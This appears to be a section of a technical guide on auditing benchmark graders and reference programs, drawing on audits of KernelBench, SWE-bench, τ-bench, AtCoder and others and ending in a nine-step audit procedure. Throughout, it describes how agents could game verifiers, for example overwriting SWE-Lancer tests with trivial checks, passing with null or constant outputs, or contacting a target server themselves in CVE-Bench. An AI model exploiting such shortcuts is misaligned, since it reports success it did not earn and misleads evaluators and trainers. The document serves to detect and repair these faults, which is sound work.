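- The outputs are empty. If both programs return an empty list, there are no pairs of values to compare, and the statement "all pairs agree" is true.
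- The candidate supplies the evidence. The fluid simulator in ReviveBench that always reported a divergence of zero passed because the verifier read the reported value instead of calculating it.

The calibration run misses the crash and the empty output because the reference's result matches itself in both cases. It also misses the NaN fault if the comparison rule has the form described above. A candidate that crashes on purpose exposes the crash fault immediately, but a null candidate can miss it because it might not crash.

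An agent can also overwrite the tests. Zhu and colleagues describe how this could happen in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs. Its tests were in a password-protected archive, but anyone could list and overwrite the archive's files without the password. An agent could replace each test with a check that 1 equals 1 and score 100% without doing any of the jobs.

### Agents that do nothing

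In the same paper, Zhu and colleagues ran a null candidate, an agent that does nothing, on τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents. These agents talk to a simulated customer and change records in a database, and the verifier compares the final database with the expected one. The null candidate passed 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o solved 35% of the airline tasks.

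The expected databases were correct. In these tasks, a customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should leave the booking unchanged, which an agent that never looks up the ticket also does. As with KernelBench's problem 80, a candidate can give the right answer without doing the work. An agent that tries to help and makes a mistake scores lower than one that never replies.

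Zhu and colleagues found a related fault in WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites. The expected answer to some of its tasks is "N/A", and the language model that grades them accepted an empty reply.

τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, still had the problem when Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) audited 146 of its airline and banking tasks in *Veritas*. They were building a system that writes verifiers automatically, and first needed to know which official verdicts they could trust. Each task comes with a reference sequence of actions, which they altered mechanically to make the probes. They left out one action or slightly changed one value to make a near miss, and added a harmless lookup to make a correct variant.

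| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| All probes got the right verdict | 89 |
| The null candidate failed, but at least one near miss passed | 33 |
| The null candidate passed the database comparison | 24 |

The last two rows cover the 57 tasks whose verifiers lacked full power. In 24 of them, the reference sequence never changes the database, so a null candidate, which does nothing, leaves it in the expected state. In 23 of those 24, the verifier checks only the database, so the null candidate receives full marks. In the other 33 tasks, the verifier caught an average of 53% of the near misses. These verifiers all reject a null candidate, so an auditor who tried only that would have cleared them.

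None of the 146 verifiers rejected a correct variant. This is weak evidence that they accept other correct solutions, since the variants differed from the reference only in harmless extras.

### Random numbers in a survival analysis

Zhang, Bai and colleagues also audited 82 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark with a separate grading program for each task. One task asks for a survival analysis, which estimates how long it takes until an event such as a death. The grader searches the submitted script for five text patterns, and a single line of code that never runs can satisfy all five. The grader passed a solution that used random numbers in place of the survival times.

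Another grader checks a program that moves customer transactions from one system to another. The grader compares five totals but never checks which customer each transaction belongs to, so a program that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer" received full marks.

To find such faults, a language-model agent read about 43,000 lines of grading code and reported 723 suspected defects. A second agent tried to refute each report, with any doubt counting against it, and 158 survived. The researchers then ran counterexamples for 70 of these:

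| Outcome | Suspected defects |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 36 |
| Refuted | 2 |
| Counterexample failed to run | 1 |
| Inconclusive | 31 |

The 36 confirmed defects affect 27 of the 82 tasks, or about a third. Including suspected defects that survived attempts to refute them but were not confirmed by a test would raise this to 62 tasks.

The 31 cases were inconclusive because the reference solution itself did not receive full marks. If the reference and a deliberately wrong solution both score 80 out of 100, the wrong solution has lost no points for its error. But the missing 20 points might come from a part of the grader that the auditors' computer could not run. The reference's low score could also indicate a false negative. The audit excluded these cases, so it may have left out some of the worst graders.

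The same difficulty removed half the tasks from another part of the audit. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has agents work at a computer's command line, and its tests examine the files the agents leave behind. Of the 66 tasks, 22 had reference solutions that failed the tasks' own tests, 10 produced no verdict, and one had an environment that could not be built. Zhang, Bai and colleagues attribute these failures to their own setup.

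### When the probe is wrong

On the other 33 Terminal-Bench tasks, Zhang, Bai and colleagues made 133 altered solutions by cutting the reference script short or damaging its output files. The official tests accepted 44 of them. Inspection showed that 34 still met every requirement, for example because the missing line only printed a message. The other 10 were false positives, so counting all 44 would have overstated their number more than fourfold.

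They faced a similar choice with DeepSWE, a benchmark of programming tasks whose tests are meant to accept any working implementation. They removed one block of changed lines at a time from each reference patch (a set of changes to existing code). On 36 of 106 tasks, at least one incomplete patch still received full marks. When they removed single lines instead, this happened on 50 tasks, but on at least 18 of those the missing line was a comment or documentation, so they reported only the 36.

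Probes with errors just below and just above a limit can test whether a grader enforces it. In MCP-Atlas, a language model grades answers and is told to allow numerical errors of up to 5%. The model wrongly rejected values that were 4% off on 100 of 500 tasks and wrongly accepted values that were 6% off on 40. It also changed its verdict on 72 tasks when it graded the same answer twice.

Replacing official verifiers with generated ones does not solve these problems. On Terminal-Bench, the verifiers that Veritas wrote rejected the null candidate on 97% of tasks but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions.

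### Six successful attacks on a tested grader

Developers can probe a benchmark's graders while building it. Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) did this in *APIFlow-Bench* for 467 tasks in which an agent sends a series of dependent requests to simulated web services. Before admitting a task, they required its grader to fail a blank submission and pass the reference solution. They then corrupted the evidence for each check in the grader and required the submission to fail.

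This third test is useful because a grader can contain checks that never affect the verdict. Suppose the grader is meant to check a booking's flight number and passenger name, but the name check always succeeds. A blank submission fails on the flight number, so the fault stays hidden until someone submits the right flight with the wrong name.

A reviewer then attacked the finished grader, looking for correct solutions that it rejected and wrong ones that it accepted, and six attacks succeeded.

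| Fault in the grader or task | Effect |
|---|---|
| The check expected the status code 200, but a correct request returned 201 | rejected correct work |
| The answer needed a currency unit that the agent had no way to learn | rejected correct work |
| The agent could copy the graded value from data it already had | accepted a shortcut |
| A summary page gave the total that the agent was meant to collect from many pages | accepted a shortcut |
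| Guessing one web address gave the final value | accepted a shortcut |
| The agent could read a value before the step that was meant to produce it | accepted a shortcut |

The automatic tests missed the four shortcuts because they used blank submissions, which have no value, and corrupted ones, which have the wrong value. To find a shortcut, someone has to think about how an agent might get the right value without the intended steps.

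Wan and colleagues repaired all six known faults, but there may have been more, because one reviewer found the six in a single pass and nobody recorded how many attacks failed.

Even after the repairs, none of the 19 models that Wan and colleagues tested passed any of 18 tasks, in 95 attempts per task. Each task's reference solution passes, so the tasks are solvable, but the grader checks intermediate steps that the shortened instructions don't mention. Wan and colleagues leave open whether the models lacked the skill or the information.

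### Reward verifiers with planted bugs

Probes can also test a verifier before anyone uses it to train a model. Ray wrote three deliberately buggy verifiers and generated wrong answers for each. The mathematics verifier could accept a wrong final answer if the right number appeared earlier in the response. The tool-request verifier checked that the required fields were present but not what they contained. The code verifier ran only tests that the candidate could see, and also accepted a program that only printed the expected result.

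| Verifier | Wrong answers per run | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 120 | 0.83 |
| Tool requests | 500 | 0.87 |
| Code | 100 | 0.56 |

Ray planted the bugs and designed many of the wrong answers to trigger them, so these rates depend on the choice of answers and do not estimate how often verifiers in use accept wrong answers. Adding 100 wrong answers that the mathematics verifier rejects would lower its rate from 0.83 to 0.45. Stricter versions of the three verifiers accepted none of the wrong answers, but that result also depends on the choice of answers.

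Such rates are more useful for comparing versions of one verifier on the same probes. In a separate run, the code verifier accepted 55 of 100 wrong programs. That number fell to 26 when the verifier stopped accepting printed text, and hidden tests reduced it to zero.

Ray also tested math-verify, an existing tool for checking mathematical answers. It accepted 10 of 60 responses that Ray had labelled wrong. All ten mentioned the right value in a sentence but didn't mark it as the final answer. Accepting them is a fault only if the task required the marking. A stricter checker accepted none of them but could read only 76% of all responses, compared with 90% for math-verify.

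### The AtCoder audit

Xie and colleagues looked for wrong programs among those AtCoder had already accepted, instead of building their own. They took up to 200 accepted submissions for each of 106 problems, 20,375 in all. Five coding agents wrote up to 50 test inputs per problem without seeing the official tests or the submissions.

Tests by OpenAI's Codex, one of five agents, exposed 589 faulty submissions, or 2.9% of the sample. The five agents together exposed 906. The sample consists of each problem's earliest submissions, so 2.9% is not an estimate for the whole site.

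The larger vote and the rounding check removed 140 of Codex's findings that rested on the eight-program oracle, leaving the 589. Xie and colleagues then ran two more checks on them.

| Check | Fault it looks for | Result for the 589 findings |
|---|---|---|
| Program that checks inputs against the problem's rules | the input is illegal | none withdrawn |
| Newly written solutions | accepted programs share an error | no expected output overturned |

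People also reviewed 203 of the findings from all five agents and overturned none.

The check for illegal inputs mattered more for the other agents. Across all five, it removed 1,094 submissions that had failed only on illegal inputs, more than the 906 that remained. The input checkers also had to pass their own probes by accepting every official input, which is legal by definition, and rejecting an empty one.

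The audit used eight accepted programs as its oracle. With one, it would have confirmed 92.5% of the 589 findings, and with three, all of them. These figures cover only real findings, so they don't measure how many false alarms a smaller oracle would have added.

In a second experiment, Xie and colleagues tested how useful consensus among candidate programs was on recent problems from the contest site Codeforces. The expected outputs came from up to three accepted human solutions. On 15 of 1,795 inputs, another answer got more votes from the language-model programs than the expected one did, but the expected answer was right each time. On AtCoder, they sided with the larger vote over the oracle, but those votes came from human-written programs that had passed the official tests.

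AtCoder's official tests still caught 93.6% of submissions with known bugs, slightly more than any of the agents' tests, which caught 91.9% to 93.2%. The official tests and the agents' tests miss different programs, so using both catches more than using either alone.

### Tests written around one patch

In SWE-bench, a model tries to fix a real bug in an open-source project, and its fix is graded with the tests that came with the developers' fix, the reference patch. These tests can depend on choices that only the patch's author made, even though they don't compare the model's program with the patch directly.

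In 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that experts had already reviewed. The audit covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required particular implementation details and rejected correct solutions that lacked them.

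In one task, for the tool pylint, the tests load a function named get_annotation. If a patch does the same work in a function with another name, the tests stop with an error before they check any behaviour. In another task, for the mathematics library SymPy, the developers' patch repaired three separate faults, but the task describes only one. OpenAI reports that models often repaired the described fault correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

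The 138 tasks were not a random sample. Tasks whose tests reject correct solutions are more likely to be among those a good model fails, so 59.4% is probably much higher than the rate for the whole benchmark. If none of the other 362 tasks had such faults, the overall rate would be about 16%. The audit is also likely to miss tests that are too lenient, since a model usually passes those. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which wrong patches passed the tests for 5.2% of the tasks.

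Probes built from the reference patch did not expose the narrow tests. Zhang, Bai and colleagues examined 140 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Every reference patch passed, and on all but two tasks the verifier consistently rejected both an empty patch and, where they could make one, a patch with a line missing. The probes included no correct solutions written by someone else, which are the kind that the pylint tests reject.

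OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. A secondary account, NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*, reports that the audit covered 731 public tasks and found four types of fault, including overly strict tests. The 30% therefore also includes tasks broken for other reasons.

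### What disagreement proves without a right answer

Both the AtCoder audit and the SWE-bench audits needed extra evidence to decide who was wrong. But disagreement proves something even without that evidence. Suppose every input has exactly one right output, and let

- e_R be the share of inputs on which the reference is wrong,
- e_C be the share on which the candidate is wrong,
- d be the share on which their outputs differ.

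Two different outputs can't both be right, so at least one program is wrong on every input where they differ. The inputs on which R is wrong and those on which C is wrong must together cover the whole share d, which gives

e_R + e_C ≥ d.

If a reference program and the program it grades differ on 10% of inputs, their error rates add up to at least 10%, so at least one of them is wrong on 5% or more. The disagreement rate alone isn't enough to determine which one. With the defective median function, the two programs differ on 1% of inputs, and the reference is the one that is wrong on all of them.

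The sum can be larger than d because both programs may be wrong on the same input. Let b be the share on which they give different wrong outputs and s the share on which they give the same wrong output. An input of the first type adds two errors but only one difference, while an input of the second type adds two errors and no difference. The exact relation is therefore

e_R + e_C = d + b + 2s.

Versions 8 and 20 in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed on 323 and 936 of a million tests, a total of 1,259 failures, and version 20 failed every test that version 8 failed. The two differed on 613 tests if their wrong outputs always matched when both failed, and on 936 if they never matched. Either count is a valid lower bound on their total failures, but an underestimate. In the extreme case, two programs with the same bug never differ, and the lower bound is zero.

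Disagreement also limits how far apart the two error rates can be. The outputs differ wherever the candidate is wrong and the reference is right, so e_C is at most e_R + d. Likewise, e_R is at most e_C + d. If separate evidence shows that the reference is wrong on at most 2% of inputs, a candidate that differs from it on 10% is wrong on between 8% and 12%. Without such evidence, the candidate's error rate could be anything from 0 to 100%.

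The argument holds only if the input is legal and has a single right output. If rounding is allowed, so that an output within 0.001 of the exact value counts as right, two right outputs can differ by up to 0.002, and only a larger difference proves an error.

Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, apply a similar bound to programs by one language model. They define incoherence as the probability that two programs, which the model writes independently for the same task, give different outputs on a random input. Both programs come from the same source, so they have the same expected error rate E. Their combined expected error is 2E, and the incoherence I can't exceed it:

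I ≤ 2E.

If two such programs differ on 30% of inputs on average, the model's expected error rate is at least 15%. Dividing by two is valid here because both programs are equally likely to be wrong. It would be a mistake when comparing a reference with a candidate, because the two usually have different authors.

To estimate incoherence, Valentin and colleagues had each of 16 models write ten programs per task for HumanEval and MBPP. If a model's programs for a task disagreed, the researchers inferred that the model made errors on that task. This method detected 66% of the tasks with errors on HumanEval and 69% on MBPP. It produced no false alarms, because the programs of a model that is always right can't disagree. Writing 50 programs per task instead of ten raised the detection rate by eight percentage points.

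Ranking the models by incoherence also gave an order close to their ranking by measured errors, with correlations of 0.94 on HumanEval and 0.92 on MBPP, where 1 would mean identical rankings. So incoherence may be enough to choose between models when no trustworthy reference exists. But a model that makes the same mistake every time has zero incoherence, so this method can't distinguish it from a model that is always right.

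Some of the undetected errors could also be faults in the benchmarks. If all ten programs agree but differ from the benchmark's own solution, the task counts as an error the method missed, even when the benchmark's solution is the wrong one.

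## How to audit a reference program used for grading

An audit must test whether the reference's outputs are correct and whether the verifier can distinguish correct candidates from incorrect ones. Both tests are needed because the faulty median function fails only the first, while KernelBench's problem 80 fails mainly the second.

Most of the nine steps in the table have published precedents. Zhu and colleagues wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers a benchmark's tasks, grading and reporting. Zhang, Bai and colleagues put official verifiers through up to five "gates" before trusting their verdicts. The verifier had to accept the reference solution, accept some candidates and reject others, and give the same verdicts in three repeated runs. Removing any single check had to change the verdict on at least one candidate, and a person had to judge every unexpected verdict. The order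 of the steps and the parts marked in the table are a synthesis, not a published standard.

| Step | Published recommendation |
|---|---|
| 1. State whether the specification or the reference has authority | none; synthesis |
| 2. Run the reference repeatedly | Zhu and colleagues; Zhang, Bai and colleagues |
| 3. Measure how its output varies | METR; Lange and colleagues; Zhu and colleagues |
| 4. Submit null and constant candidates | Zhang, Bai and colleagues for null candidates; the reference's own typical output is synthesis |
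| 5. Submit near misses | Zhang, Bai and colleagues; Ray |
| 6. Submit an independent correct solution | Zhu and colleagues recommend an automatic solver; its independence is synthesis |
| 7. Compare the reference with answers derived by hand | Liu and colleagues |
| 8. Investigate every disagreement | Zhang, Bai and colleagues; Liu and colleagues; the decision table is synthesis |
| 9. Repair, re-score and publish the version | Zhu and colleagues; Liu and colleagues |

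### Step 1: Decide what has authority

Before anyone looks for bugs, the benchmark's developers should decide for each task whether the specification or the reference takes precedence when they disagree. If the reference takes precedence, as in ProgramBench, step 7 can only show that the documentation is misleading.

The developers should also list which materials count as part of the specification, because a description, a code comment and a worked example can contradict one another. In problem 80, for example, the comments describe an output with 1,024 columns, but the code returns an output with only one.

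They also need to state which inputs are legal. *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that speed up programs, includes the permitted values in a task's definition if the program works only on some inputs, such as a special class of matrices. Without such a statement, nobody can tell whether a crash in a later step is a bug. If the developers can't settle these points, the task isn't ready for grading.

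### Step 2: Run the reference repeatedly

The auditor runs the reference several times on the same inputs and looks for crashes, invalid numbers and outputs that differ between runs. *RESOLVE* (2026), a system for checking GPU programs, does this by computing a hash (a short fingerprint) of all the memory after each run. Comparing the hashes also reveals differences that haven't reached the output.

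A few runs reliably reveal only frequent faults. If a reference gives a different output in one run out of ten, three runs have about a 27% chance of revealing it, and 29 runs are needed for a 95% chance. Small differences in output between runs may be harmless, since parallel programs can add the same numbers in a different order each time, which can affect rounding. If the differences come close to the tolerance, the developers should keep the order constant or reconsider the tolerance.

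Screening for invalid numbers removes very little. Zhang and colleagues combined KernelBench's 250 tasks with four input distributions and dropped only two of the 1,000 combinations because the reference failed or returned an infinite or undefined result. But finite outputs can also be useless. Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring the Checker* that two Level 3 references differ from the same calculation in 64-bit precision by more than the benchmark's tolerance. One produces outputs as large as 10^20 and differs at 352 positions. The other is off by up to 0.74.

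On such a task, a candidate can fail because it is more accurate than the reference. The developers should change the inputs or starting weights until the results at the two precisions agree, or drop the task.

### Step 3: Measure how the output varies

The next test is whether changing the input changes the output by more than the verifier's tolerance. Lange and colleagues removed a KernelBench task if its outputs had a standard deviation below 0.01 across different inputs and weights, or if new random inputs changed the output by less than 0.01. A benchmark with a different tolerance needs different limits.

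Inputs and weights should vary separately. Sakana's version of problem 23 returns an average of some of its weights, so its output varies if both change at once, even though the input has no effect. The pseudocode therefore holds the weights fixed while it changes the input:

```
for each set of weights w:
    for each input distribution D:
        outputs = reference(x, w) for five inputs x drawn from D
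        if the largest difference between outputs <= tolerance:
            report "input has no visible effect" for (w, D)
```

If the report covers only the standard distribution, new inputs may fix the task. If it covers every distribution and every set of weights, the calculation itself probably cancels out, and the developers have to change the reference or drop the task.

### Step 4: Submit null and constant candidates

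The auditor now submits programs that do no work, including one that returns the reference's own typical output:

```
samples = reference outputs on the grading inputs
for v in [empty output, zeros, average(samples), most common sample]:
    if the verifier accepts a program that always returns v:
        report v
if the verifier accepts a program that crashes:
    report "crash"
```

Any acceptance means that the task can't distinguish work from no work. The developers should withhold its scores until they know why.

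If zeros pass because the right outputs are smaller than the tolerance, an extra comparison rule can help. *HPCAgent-Bench* checks each number separately and then checks the whole output, requiring

‖c − r‖ ≤ rtol × ‖r‖,

where c is the candidate's output, r the reference's, rtol the relative tolerance, and ‖ ‖ the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For a long softmax, a candidate that returns zeros has an error equal to the whole of ‖r‖, so it fails. In problem 80, both sides of the formula are 0 and zeros still pass.

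A verifier that rejects every null candidate may still accept other shortcuts. Liu and colleagues ran a baseline without an agent on every ReviveBench task, and it failed all of them, but the fluid-flow task's verifier accepted a program that contained no simulator.

### Step 5: Submit near misses

Near misses show which mistakes the tests overlook. The auditor collects typical errors, builds a program with each, and follows up the ones that pass:

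```
for each near miss m:
    if the verifier accepts m:
        search for a legal input x on which m is wrong
        if the search finds one: add x to the tests
        otherwise: set m aside as possibly harmless
```

Du and colleagues did this on a large scale for KernelBench. They used fixed rules to make 10,303 altered copies of correct GPU programs, then scored the tests only on the 7,384 copies for which they had a valid input that exposed the fault. KernelBench's own five tests, with a tolerance of 0.01, missed 1,248 (16.9%) of these copies.

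| Kind of fault | Example | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | minus instead of plus | 8.7% |
| Indexing | rows and columns swapped | 14.4% |
| Meaning of an operation | ties resolved differently | 14.9% |
| Boundary | last, partly filled block skipped | 22.9% |
| Synchronisation | threads don't wait for one another | 27.8% |
| Precision | sums kept in 16-bit numbers | 78.6% |

An auditor who tried only wrong signs would have thought the tests much better than they are. The precision figure needs some caution, because a less precise program is wrong only if the task requires more precision.

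More random inputs of the same kind would not have closed these gaps. Du and colleagues instead chose two inputs per task to expose particular faults, and these detected 98.0% of the faults. Inputs chosen using only half of the faults still detected 94.8% of the other half. When Du and colleagues scored the stricter tests by Zhang and colleagues, the four input distributions raised the detection rate by 4.0 percentage points, and the tighter tolerance raised it by another 4.5.

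Step 5 tests how sensitive the verifier is, but not whether the reference is correct. Du and colleagues altered only programs that already agreed with KernelBench's references, so their standard for correctness included any bugs in those references.

### Step 6: Submit an independent correct solution

Someone who hasn't seen the reference writes a solution from the specification, using any method it prescribes. If the verifier rejects this solution, the auditor goes to step 8 before changing anything, because the new solution may be the faulty one. If the verifier accepts it, both authors may still have misread the specification in the same way.

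The solution should go through the verifier again whenever the inputs change, because harsher inputs can make correct programs fail. When a program adds thousands of large positive and negative numbers, they can nearly cancel and leave a small result with a comparatively large rounding error. In a test by Du and colleagues with sums of 4,096 terms, a correct program failed after they multiplied such inputs by 300.

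They also rebuilt Sarkar's fuzzer from its published description, since no code was available, and it rejected correct programs 107 times. Errors in the rebuilding may have caused some of those rejections. In an earlier version of their audit, they had seen similar rejections because they wrongly guessed one of the distributions used by Zhang and colleagues. They noticed the mistake when they ran a known correct program.

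### Step 7: Derive some answers by hand

The auditor uses the specification to work out the correct output for a few inputs before looking at what the reference program returns. The specification's worked examples should come first. After that, the most useful inputs are the smallest legal ones and at least one for each case the specification distinguishes. For a median function, these are lists of one, two, three and four elements, plus a list with repeated values.

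Auditors should test large numerical programs on inputs with obvious answers. For example, multiplying a matrix by the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, must return the original matrix. The hand-derived answers should stay with the task as permanent tests, as Liu and colleagues recommend, so that a later change to the reference can't bring the error back unnoticed.

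If the specification has authority, one confirmed mismatch proves the reference defective. A handful of matches proves little about other inputs.

### Step 8: Investigate every disagreement

Steps 6 and 7, and ordinary submissions, produce inputs on which two answers differ. The auditor first checks that the input is legal, then that both answers measure the same quantity, and only then asks which answer is right. This order keeps the auditor from "correcting" a reference that computed a different quantity. The examples in the table concern medians.

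| Finding | Example | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Reference wrong | for [3, 7], the specification gives 5 and the reference returns 7 | repair the reference and regrade |
| Candidate wrong | for [3, 7], the reference returns 5 and the candidate returns 3 | keep the verdict, and keep the input as a test |
| Specification ambiguous | it says only "the middle value", and [3, 7] has none | clarify the text and ask for new attempts, or accept every reasonable answer |
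| Different quantities | for [3, 3, 7], one side removes duplicates first and gets 5, while the other gets 3 | make both sides follow the same rule, then compare again |

The first two findings can apply to the same input, because both programs may be wrong.

Some passes are worth investigating as well. Zhu and colleagues recommend checking outliers in trial runs, such as easy tasks that every agent fails. In CVE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents attack web applications, they noticed that agents always passed the test for one kind of attack. The agent was supposed to make the application contact a forbidden server, but the test checked only whether anyone had contacted it, so agents could pass by contacting it themselves. Blocking this shortcut lowered success rates by 10%.

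For GPU programs, implausible speed is a similar warning. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, the release note for a revised version of the benchmark, explains how to calculate the shortest time the hardware allows. An H100 processor needs at least 0.138 milliseconds to multiply two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers, so a program that finishes sooner can't have done the work. The check is weak for small tasks because their minimum times are so short. The multiplication in the original problem 80 needs about a thousandth as many operations, and the hardware could do those in less time than it takes to start a GPU program.

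### Step 9: Repair, re-score and publish the version

After finding a defect, the developers have four main choices, which differ in how much work it takes to make old scores comparable with new ones.

| Choice | When it fits | Making old scores comparable |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the task | no sensible repair exists | recalculate from the results for each task; nothing has to run again |
| Change its inputs | the reference is right, but the inputs hide mistakes | run saved programs again; ask for new attempts if models relied on the old inputs as part of the task |
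| Fix the reference | its output contradicts the specification | regrade saved programs; ask for new attempts if models saw the old reference |
| Accept several answers | the specification permits them | regrade saved programs; scores can only rise |

Whether developers drop tasks with defective references or fix the references affects the score, even when the model's programs stay the same. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, five of them with defective references, and a model passes 80 tasks, including one of the five. Dropping the five tasks gives 79 out of 95, or 83.2%. If the developers instead fix the references and three of the model's programs for those five tasks then pass, the score is 82%.

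Dropping tasks with defective references takes the least work, but it is easy to drop too many. Wiedemann and colleagues used the same filtered KernelBench tasks as Lange and colleagues, but say that removing only those with small outputs, low variation or little effect of the input would have kept 223 of the 250. They add that tasks with inefficient references can stay, since the comparison between systems is still fair, and that the language model Lange and colleagues used to identify these tasks was sometimes wrong.

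Scaling Intelligence Lab repaired tasks where it could and replaced only those it couldn't fix. Some Level 2 programs, for instance, averaged their values down to a single number and then applied softmax, which always returns 1 for a single number. The lab reordered these steps. It also enlarged many inputs, which raised the reference's time for ReLU from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds. Speedups on the old and new versions therefore can't be compared, as the new version number indicates.

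According to the release note, the outputs of every repaired task should vary with the input. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues still found three references with constant outputs in KernelBench, so auditors have to repeat the earlier steps after a repair. Ray recommends new probes for this, because a verifier may have been adjusted to the old ones. Ray also warns that a stricter verifier can reject valid answers.

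The published version should list every changed task by number and give the scores of the same saved programs before and after the change. Such a list prevents confusion like that over METR's filters, which removed 43 tasks according to the release note but 45 according to METR. Ray's system stores the verifier's version with every verdict, which makes it possible to find the results that a repair affects. Zhu and colleagues want developers to describe any remaining flaw and estimate its effect on the scores. They found no acknowledgment of weaknesses in eight of the ten benchmarks they assessed.

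### The median function and problem 80

The two faulty references from earlier examples fail at almost opposite points in the procedure.

| Step | Median with the two-element bug | Problem 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Authority | the specification, so the bug is a defect | if the comments count, the output has the wrong shape |
| 2. Repeated runs | finds nothing | finds nothing |
| 3. Variation | finds nothing | finds the fault: always zero |
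| 4. Constant candidates | finds nothing | finds the fault: zeros pass |
| 5. Near misses | finds nothing, unless one happens to have the same bug | finds the fault: a program without the matrix multiplication passes |
| 6. Independent solution | finds the fault if a test list has two elements | finds nothing: the solution also returns zeros |
| 7. Answers by hand | finds the fault with [3, 7] | finds no mismatch, though the person would probably notice the cancellation |
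| 8. Disagreements | reference wrong | nothing to investigate |
| 9. Repair | fix the reference and regrade | drop the task, or change the calculation and ask for new attempts |

Both references survive step 2, and both would also pass an ordinary calibration run. An audit that stopped there would approve them.

Step 6 can miss the median bug by chance. With lengths from 1 to 100, there is a 36.6% chance that 100 random lists contain none of length two. The auditor can remove this risk without running more tests by using one list of each length.

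Taking the maximum of each column instead of each row could repair Problem 80, but that fix is a guess at what the author intended, and it would give models a different program to speed up. Dropping the task, as Zhang and colleagues did, keeps old results usable.

### How many tasks to audit

Computers can run steps 2 to 5 on every task, but a person has to examine the results. Steps 6 to 8 take much more human time. Zhu and colleagues recommend sampling when resources are limited, and estimating the uncertainty.

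Suppose auditors check 60 randomly chosen tasks from a large benchmark and find no defects. If a share p of all tasks is defective, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^60, which falls to 5% when p is 4.9%. At 95% confidence, the benchmark's defect rate could therefore still be as high as about 5%. When auditors find no defects, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tasks checked, and getting it below 1% takes 299 tasks. If auditors find one defect among 60 tasks, the limit is about 8%.

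The limit is slightly lower for a small benchmark, because the sample covers more of it. If an audit of 60 of KernelBench's 250 tasks finds no defects, up to 10 of the 250 could still be defective. A random sample of 60 would miss all three constant-output tasks 44% of the time, so the automatic steps should cover the whole benchmark.

These figures assume that the audit always recognises a defective task. That isn't true if the defect is rare within the task's inputs. If the reference is wrong on a share q of inputs and the auditor checks m random ones, the chance of noticing is 1 − (1 − q)^m. Dividing 4.9% by this chance gives the defect rate that 60 clean tasks still allow. For defects that affect 1% of inputs, as in the median function, the results are:

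| Random inputs checked per task | Chance of noticing the defect | Defect rate still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 51% |
| 100 | 63% | 7.7% |
| 300 | 95% | 5.1% |

An audit that runs ten random inputs per task might find nothing even if half of the benchmark's references have a bug that affects one input in a million. To have a 95% chance of finding such a bug in a given reference, the auditor would need about three million random inputs for that task. Testing the boundary cases in the specification is more likely to find it.
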